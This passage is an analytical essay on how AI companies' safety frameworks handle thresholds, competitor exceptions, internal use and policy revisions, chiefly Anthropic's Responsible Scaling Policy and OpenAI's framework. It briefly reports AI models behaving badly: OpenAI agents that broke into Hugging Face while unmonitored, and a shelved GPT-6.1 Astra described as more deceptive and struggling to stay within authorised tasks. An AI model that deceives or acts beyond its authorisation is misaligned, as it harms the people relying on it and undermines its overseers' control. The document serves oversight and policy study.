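A company might judge the evidence in its own favour, but it might also lack the evidence it needs to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The Next Web pointed to an example of missing evidence in the August Risk Report.

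In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. A software setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached the usual reviewers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges over the eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the classifiers were designed to stop.

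Anthropic then used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

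The sample of 30 is the weak point. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have served the purpose. In that role, requests for dangerous information would have looked like ordinary work. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all five.

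Nobody relied on the wording of the policy to leave the classifiers off, so the gap was not a loophole, and an adversarial reading of the text would never have found it. But it undermines a self-assessment in a way that better wording can't fix. In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a rating of "very low" for the risk from its models because it had not considered that risk could arise on the contractor platforms. In August it revised the February rating to "low" and wrote that the discovery made it likelier that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

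An outsider's tip in April 2026 revealed another problem on the same platforms. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

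Anthropic has tried using AI as an internal critic. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model called the section candid overall but objected that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. This was more open than the policy required, but a model trained by the company is hardly an independent reviewer, as Mythos 5 pointed out at the start.

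### Decisions against the company's interest

Companies sometimes use their discretion to err on the side of caution rather than to stay below a threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger biological safeguards before it had established that the model needed them. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating.

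The November determination is another example of a company ruling against itself, since nothing in the public evidence forced Anthropic to make it. But it was easier to make because it halted no work and perhaps triggered no firm duty. Anthropic was also writing for investors, who can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, whereas it describes its safety policy as voluntary. These cases suggest that companies will rule against themselves when the consequences are bearable, but they are weaker evidence that a company would do so when the ruling would stop a valuable model.

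METR's assessment is stronger evidence of good faith, because Anthropic could not know in advance what METR would find. Mowshowitz quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". The access included data on training and computing power, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. While courting investors, Anthropic then let METR publish the view that the threshold might have been crossed months earlier. METR could also tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

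Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Evaluators with that access could look for gaps like the one on the contractor platforms while they were still open. They would also have seen the 1.97 before August. Version 3.4 of the policy does not include this arrangement, and it still requires external review only once Anthropic concludes that one of its models is highly capable.

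## Testing the exceptions

An exception may excuse a company from applying safeguards even after it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. Some exceptions are easy to find because they follow words such as "unless" or "only if", but others are in footnotes, definitions and appendices. The competitor clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, was in a footnote. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

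A narrowly worded promise can also contain an unstated exception. When OpenAI requires a safeguard "before external deployment", it exempts internal use. The reader can find these exceptions by going through the commitment table and noting which models, users and situations each promise leaves out.

The reader then asks who can invoke each exception, on what evidence, with what notice, and when it ends. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, for example, specifies all four. A government may temporarily restrict imports only after an investigation shows that they are causing or threatening serious injury to a domestic industry. It must notify the other members and normally lift the restriction within four years, or eight with an extension.

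### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area, subject to four conditions. Fortune reported criticism of the clause a day after its publication.

| Condition | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
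| OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did | Partly: they can test a model the rival has released, but not one it has only developed |
| OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | No: OpenAI doesn't promise to publish this assessment |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | Partly: they can read an acknowledgement, but may not notice that one is missing |
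| OpenAI stays "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to validate this | Partly: they need details of both companies' safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't specify who will get its information |

If OpenAI reduced its safeguards without acknowledging it, outsiders would find that hard to notice. OpenAI calls its published list of safeguards illustrative, so they have no fixed baseline for comparison.

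The last condition compares safeguards and ignores how dangerous the models are. Suppose a rival's filters stop 30 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 percent. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 31 percent and still be more protective. But if its model were capable enough that each successful request did twice as much harm, its product would be about twice as dangerous as the rival's. OpenAI's model could even be Critical when the rival's is only High, although the word "accordingly" counts against a large adjustment there. An honest assessment of overall risk should rule out both outcomes, but that assessment is the one condition outsiders can't check at all.

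The clause also has no end date. If the rival improves its safeguards, OpenAI has to tighten its own to keep them stronger than the rival's, but OpenAI has not promised to return to its earlier standard if the rival withdraws its model.

In OpenAI's announcement of the framework, the clause applies when a rival "releases" a high-risk system. The framework's wording is "develop or release", so OpenAI could invoke the clause over a rival's model that no outsider has seen.

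OpenAI may not need the competitor clause to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and their safeguards. If the group accepts a weaker filter because a rival's model is already available, OpenAI has made much the same adjustment as the clause allows, without acknowledging it or keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could reply that the clause governs such cases, since its conditions would otherwise be pointless. That is the better reading, but checking whether OpenAI had followed it would require seeing the group's internal reasoning.

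### Anthropic's marginal risk argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets few absolute requirements, so it doesn't need a clause for lowering required safeguards. Anthropic instead has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may argue there that its models add little to the risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

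If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies even partly on the marginal risk argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

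These terms are better than OpenAI's in two respects. Anthropic publishes the argument in a report, though it may redact parts, and the argument expires unless Anthropic makes it again in the next report, three to six months later. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks from its models even when the models' marginal contribution is small.

The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. Presumably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do, and they need approval only if they decide it did. A report with five reasons for going ahead could list marginal risk as a minor one, even if the other four would not have been enough without it.

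There is also a gap in timing, because the board and the Trust approve Risk Reports but Anthropic does not publish one with every model. Suppose it releases a much more capable model shortly after a report, mainly because a rival already sells something similar. It must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but the policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis. They might not vote until the next Risk Report, months after the release.

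### When Anthropic promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy lists the only two circumstances in which Anthropic commits to delaying a model for safety. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Anthropic's position | What it knows about competitors | Promise to delay |
|---|---|---|
| No highly capable model, and none imminent | Anything | None |
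| Has one, or soon will | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Has one, or soon will | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | Until Anthropic matches or exceeds their risk reduction |
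| Has one, or soon will | At least one such competitor lacks strong safety measures | None |
| Has one, or soon will | Too little evidence to establish a lead or competitors' safety | None |

Anthropic makes a weaker promise when a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It will make "a significant effort" to match the safeguard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

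The scenario in the last row may be the most common. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and says it will then use its "best judgment". The company therefore tends to be free to proceed when it is uncertain.

Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one relevant competitor lacks strong safety measures. If it has five relevant competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of having strong measures, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. Even if all five did, Anthropic would need strong evidence about each one for the duty to apply.

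The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead requires a delay no longer than that lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs nine months of safety work, it has to delay for four months at most. It could then go ahead with at least five months of that work undone, unless its competitors turned out to have strong safety measures.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold on the basis of expected future models. That probably doesn't trigger the duty to commission an external review, but Appendix A also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If the expected models are that close, whether Appendix A requires a delay depends on Anthropic's competitors. Clear evidence that none of them is near would be hard to find, since OpenAI wrote in August that frontier capabilities were "rapidly accelerating". So would strong evidence that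 OpenAI had contained catastrophic risk, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Appendix A therefore probably required no delay.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had allowed for such a pause in April 2026, when it added to Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the commitments do not cover.

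The pause suggests Anthropic meant this sentence seriously. But a promise to consider something is almost impossible to break, and a company that pauses voluntarily can decide when to resume. In the same month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". In most rows of the table, Appendix A relies on Anthropic being willing. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current, so the company had not yet written the pause into its policy.

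### Similar provisions at Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This was broader than OpenAI's clause because it covered the protocols as a whole and did not require Google DeepMind to confirm anything about a rival, announce a change or keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. The company reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer uses them. Protecting model weights, for example, does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

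Meta's uplift studies can have the same effect as a competitor clause without Meta announcing an exception. The control group may use rivals' models, so Meta might find that its own model needs no extra safeguards.

### Two companies that excuse each other

Suppose companies A and B sell equally capable models, and 1,000 attackers a year use whichever has the weaker filter. Each company's rules let it weaken its filter if this adds no more than 10 successful attacks a year to the number already possible with the other company's product.

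| Move | A's filter stops | B's filter stops | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| A relaxes | 98% | 99% | 20 |
| B relaxes | 98% | 97% | 30 |
| A relaxes again | 96% | 97% | 40 |
| After ten moves | 90% | 89% | 110 |

Neither company ever breaks its rule, yet successful attacks rise elevenfold. Each company's product becomes the excuse for the other's next move.

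OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would stop this sequence if both companies adopted it, because A and B can't each have the stronger filter. But each can be stronger on a different measure. Suppose 1,000 attackers try each product. A's identity checks turn away 50 percent, and its filter stops 99 percent of the rest. B's checks turn away 99 percent and its filter stops 50 percent of the rest, so five attackers succeed at each company.

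A now compares filters and lowers its own to 60 percent, which is still better than B's 50. B does the same with identity checks, lowering its own to 60 percent against A's 50. Each can say it is more protective than the other, but 200 attackers now succeed at each company. Only an honest assessment of overall risk would prevent this outcome.

The same thing can happen if both companies adopt Appendix A and develop highly capable models at about the same time. If each has strong evidence that the other is careful, both must keep up their standards and delay if necessary, but if neither has such evidence, neither has to delay. Both outcomes comply with the text, and which one occurs may depend on how much the companies show each other. Anthropic recognises this, writing that commitments like these may help avoid a race to the bottom if developers invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety.

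The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's footnote could also help. If B would keep its safeguards as long as A did, the risk from B's weaker safeguards is avoidable, and A shouldn't count it as part of the background. This works only if Anthropic applies the word strictly, and the policy does not explain how to decide which risks are unavoidable.

The companies themselves describe the problem in similar terms. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that AI leaders increasingly expected to need a slowdown, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the companies to act together, alongside government measures that change their incentives.

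### Internal use, trusted users and updated models

Scope exceptions apply regardless of what competitors do. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High for biology must have safeguards against misuse before external deployment, but it needs only security controls for use inside the company. A model rated High for AI self-improvement needs only security controls, whether it is deployed externally or used only inside the company. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop, partly because few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

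There are good reasons to treat internal use differently. Researchers need models without refusals to measure what the models can do, and a company knows who its employees are. But the Hugging Face break-in shows what can go wrong. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI says the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. The company was not using those safeguards on the models under test.

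In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A lighter standard for research models risks the same mistake, because the company has to predict a model's abilities before it has finished measuring them.

OpenAI has since proposed stricter practices. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Writing these into the framework would narrow the exception for internal use considerably.

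Exceptions for trusted users depend on how the company decides whom to trust. OpenAI can justify its safeguards against malicious users with "one or more" of three claims: that the model resists misuse, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. The third claim could be enough on its own. To test it, OpenAI suggests gradually widening access while watching for abuse, so some of the evidence that the vetting works would arrive only after people had access.

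Limiting access can still be prudent. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. But the number of people matters. If vetting lets through one malicious person for every 10,000 it approves, a group of 100 would have a 1 percent chance of including one, while a group of 50,000, about as many as had access to Anthropic's contractor platforms, would include five on average.

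A company can also avoid a new assessment by treating a model as a minor update. OpenAI's framework gives updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" as one example of what it covers. An update that OpenAI expected to double a model's hacking score would not fit that example. The general rule would still cover the update if it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

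A footnote creates a bigger gap. If OpenAI has found that a model is below High, versions that it fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no extra safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". A company that doesn't test the new version may have no reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Anthropic avoids this problem in its rule for extra risk analyses. It compares each publicly deployed model, whatever its label, with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. However, Anthropic still decides whether the model is significantly more capable.

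### Do the exceptions cost enough to use?

The best defence of escape clauses comes from the theory of trade agreements. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Rosendorff and Milner model two governments that each benefit from low tariffs but sometimes face unexpected pressure at home to protect an industry. A rigid agreement would collapse under enough pressure. An escape clause lets a government break the rule temporarily, accept a penalty set in advance, and return to the agreement. Such a clause makes agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided the penalty is neither too small nor too large.

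Suppose relaxing a rule is worth $10 million to a party in an ordinary year and $50 million in a crisis, while abandoning the agreement costs $40 million. If using the escape clause costs $30 million, the party complies in ordinary years and uses the clause in a crisis, gaining $20 million instead of the $10 million it would gain by leaving. If the clause costs $5 million, the party uses it every year. If it costs $60 million, the party leaves the agreement at the first crisis.

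By this standard, using OpenAI's competitor clause has some downside for the company. OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was lowering its safeguards, which could upset customers, employees and regulators. But it could use the same announcement to warn about a reckless rival and claim to be safer. The other route, through the ordinary assessment of safeguards, requires no announcement and so has almost no downside.

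Anthropic's marginal risk argument is harder to use when it plays a major role, because two bodies must approve it and the company must publish its reasoning. Neither step is needed when no scenario in Appendix A applies, because the promise to delay never takes effect and Anthropic has no exception to invoke or announce.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an international institution verifies that a government has paid the cost of using an escape clause. No outside body does this for AI companies. Most of the people a misused AI model could harm also have no part in a company's framework, whereas a country that loses sales to a new tariff is a party to the trade agreement and can demand compensation.

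The companies' recent conduct partly supports the defence. OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 at what it called "great cost", and its monitoring now uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (the running of trained models) being monitored. Competition did not prevent either step, or Anthropic's pause, so a company with an excuse to relax will not necessarily use it.

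But the theory also assumes that leaving the agreement is expensive. In the example, if leaving cost only $5 million, the party would leave even in an ordinary year, unless using the escape clause cost even less. The footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 would have required the company to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. Anthropic never reported using this exception, and was able to replace the whole commitment in February 2026 before needing it. It cited the danger that careless developers would set the pace, a situation it says "has not yet arisen".

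## Testing the power to revise

A company that can rewrite its framework at any time has little need for exceptions. To test this power, the reader puts the company's amendments, major model releases and decisions about thresholds on a single dated timeline. The reader marks each amendment as stricter, looser or neutral, then checks whether the company announced it in advance and whether it removed a duty that was about to fall due.

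Anthropic has the longest record to work with. It has revised its policy eight times since September 2023 and keeps the old versions online.

### How Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its framework, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish a new text "before any changes take effect". In version 3.4, it promises to publish it "prior to or on its effective date", so it can announce a change and rely on it the same day. The old wording was only slightly stricter, since Anthropic could have met it by publishing an hour early. Neither version guarantees outsiders time to object. Anthropic's public log dates each revision to the day it took effect and doesn't indicate that the public had advance notice.

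Anthropic's changelog can leave out important changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of the old competitor clause. In the first policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception into the clause about rivals without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's changelog for that version described "the most notable changes" but did not mention this one.

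### The timeline

The table shows the changes that matter most for this test. It leaves out the rewording of the automated research threshold.

| Date and version | Change | Direction | Relevant event nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 (2.0) | Full assessments every six months instead of three | Looser | Latest tests had finished three days late |
| 15 October 2024 (2.0) | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stricter | |
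| 31 March 2025 (2.1) | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Claude Opus 4 released 52 days later |
| 14 May 2025 (2.2) | Sophisticated insiders excluded from a security standard | Looser | Claude Opus 4 released eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 (3.0) | Commitment to pause removed | Looser | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said one threshold was getting hard to rule out |
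| 24 February 2026 (3.0) | Regular Risk Reports, covering some internal models | Stricter | |
| 29 April 2026 (3.2) | Trust may request an external review | Stricter | |
| 8 July 2026 (3.4) | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Looser | Next Risk Report published 37 days later |

Several versions contain changes in both directions, so the reader should mark each change separately.

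**Version 2.0.** The late tests were one of four shortfalls Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had also replaced a set of autonomy tests without updating the policy, left some basic elicitation techniques out of its tests, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the required safety buffer. In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it had done. For the missing techniques, it promised to change its practice by tracking such gaps.

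This was less serious than it looks. Anthropic reported the shortfalls itself, and it says the three extra days produced better tests. It had also found that the three-month schedule was crowding out more thorough work, which is a good reason for a longer interval. But a two-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay, and Anthropic instead doubled the interval.

Version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic used these levels to group its safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was for models that might, for example, significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. On 22 May 2025, about seven weeks after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Under the old promise, the tests for ASL-4 would have been due by then.

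Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, which partly served the purpose of the old promise. But setting a threshold does not provide a test for it, and a duty to reconsider a list is much easier to meet than one to produce something by a deadline.

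Version 2.2 widened an exclusion in Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and defined "sophisticated" by access instead of skill. The term covers anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't have to protect against an unskilled employee who can request access, although this is the kind of employee a thief would most like to recruit.

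Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe of the relevant kind would need many people to have an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to this. Anthropic may be right about the odds, but a single thief could post the weights online and give everyone an unguarded model at once.

The eight-day gap proves little by itself when a company releases models often. Suppose a company releases six models a year at random times. Any one revision then has about a 13 percent chance of falling in the eight days before a release (6 × 8 ÷ 365). Over eight revisions, the chance that at least one does is about 68 percent. Version 2.2 is suspicious because Anthropic narrowed the standard that its next model had to meet.

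### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI made a comparable change on 15 April 2025. Its first framework had tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. It barred OpenAI from releasing a model still rated High in any category after safeguards. The 2025 framework dropped persuasion, and OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day.

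OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for a tracked category, which cover severe harms that are sudden or irremediable. It said many of the challenges needed solutions across society, and that it would handle the rest through its rules on political uses and its investigations of misuse. This position is coherent, since propaganda usually does its damage slowly. But OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision in which it used them to exclude persuasion.

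There is no public evidence that OpenAI was about to trigger a duty under its framework when it stopped rating persuasion. It had rated earlier models, such as GPT-4o, as Medium risk for persuasion, one level below the threshold that blocked release. But once a company stops rating a risk, outsiders can no longer see whether its next model would have reached that threshold. OpenAI has since partly restored its coverage of persuasion, in the exploratory approach to harmful manipulation that it wrote for regulators.

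### What version 3.0 removed

The old commitment to pause was more specific than public debate suggests. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those did not work, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. A lack of safeguards against misuse would not by itself pause training.

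Anthropic had been applying ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, so by 2026 these steps had little remaining effect. ASL-4 mattered more. Anthropic expected its higher thresholds to require ASL-4 but had never defined that level. Version 3.0 removed two relevant promises. One was to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. The other, a general promise on the policy's first page, would have required Anthropic to stop if those safeguards proved unattainable.

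It also removed a duty that may have been much closer to taking effect. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic removed the threshold and the duty two weeks later.

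Anthropic had already done much of the work. On 10 February it also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people relying on it, as Anthropic had promised when it launched the previous model. The new Risk Reports cover similar topics, but they only have to describe the risk and explain why the benefits justify it, whereas the old duty required Anthropic to show that the risk was acceptable.

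In a less noticed change, version 3.4 drops the default for uncertain cases. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Williams and Freund point out another unexplained change, the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories.

### The case for the rewrite

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems, the first of which was ambiguous evidence about risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped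 that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and evidence this weak was unlikely to do so.

Governments had also moved slowly, with more interest in competitiveness than in safety. The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. The rewrite was a response to a collective action problem, in which a company that promised such safeguards alone might have to stop while less careful developers continued, and would then lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

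Anthropic says it considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for that, because quietly redefining the levels would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than publicly deleting the commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, argued that if crossing a threshold would force a company to pause, its staff are under pressure to conclude that the model has not crossed it. He felt this pressure himself, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. He also argued that companies know too little about the future to choose binding promises well, and that a bad promise takes effort away from more useful safety work.

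Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold gives the incentive argument some support, since nothing had to stop as a result. But METR's doubts about the August Risk Report show that assessments were still disputed after that consequence was removed.

Williams and Freund, who were speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, started out critical and became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they saw three options:

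- keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind
- keep the promise and use the competitor exception, which would reward Anthropic for arguing that its own models added little risk
- drop the promise openly and add other measures

They preferred the third, and they valued the Risk Reports because no other company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the world, and a report admitting high risk would not have the same effect. They suggested promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

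A fourth option was to keep the promise and repair the exception. Anthropic could have stated more clearly what a competitor had to do before the promise lapsed, and who had to agree that it had done so. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy in force until the exception was needed, but thought staff would then be working to two incompatible plans. That is a good objection to waiting, but it doesn't rule out a better exception.

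The collective action argument shows why a promise to pause needs an exception, which the old policy had, but not why the default should be reversed. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, this change shifts the policy from favouring caution to favouring going ahead.

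### People who relied on the old text

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz collected complaints from people who had treated the pause as a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

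Habryka also pointed to an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic seemed not to have read the policy. He cited, among other evidence, the promise that Anthropic would set conditions for halting after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. This appears to be the promise that version 2.1 dropped.

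After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that they would not move. That is a fair reading of his words, and Anthropic had always kept the right to amend the policy. But someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it would reasonably have inferred a stronger commitment from the exchange. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

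Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy at any cost. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should answer for doing so. Mowshowitz similarly preferred an open reversal to a quiet breach later, and said that what remained were statements of intent. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the new commitments "still have some heft" because outsiders could verify more of them.

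Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rushed the rewrite to release one model. It also means Anthropic had plenty of time to publish a draft and hear from people relying on the old text.

### Models the companies held back

By August 2026, Mowshowitz took such policies seriously but no longer literally, "in either direction" (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). He expects the company to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though an obviously dangerous model had crossed it even if the model is technically below. He regrets this because if-then commitments were meant to settle the response in advance, and he wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case should not count.

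The second half of his prediction has held up well for the models that companies withheld in 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision probably left it without a better product on the market for several weeks.

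OpenAI's published framework may have influenced the decision, since a deceptive model weakens any argument that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. But deception is not one of the framework's tracked categories, and the reports mention company standards without linking the decision to a clause. The decision seems to have rested mostly on judgement or on a standard that OpenAI has not published.

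Anthropic's case is clearer. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it generally, mainly because the model was so good at hacking. Version 3.0 had removed cyberattacks from the policy two months earlier, so no threshold in the policy could have required the limited release. The policy also didn't require the pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November.

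Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much, and a company that keeps a model internal is not always making a sacrifice. Anthropic is keeping Model 2 for internal use, for example. Mowshowitz thinks the model may be too dangerous to release, but that it could also be specialised for internal work or help competitors if released.

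The November pause bears on two predictions about version 3.0. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to release its models almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Five days into the pause, it is too early to tell whether it will meet that condition. Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would pause or greatly slow development on its own because of a policy like this one. So far he has been right, since Anthropic has paused only general release, and its policy did not make it pause release. Amodei still calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable".

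The best example of a clause constraining a company comes from Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the biological threshold, so it had to treat the model as above the threshold. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build the filters that ASL-3 required. Safety standards clearly still burden companies, but in 2026 the visible burdens came mostly from decisions that their published frameworks did not require.

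### Telling learning from loosening

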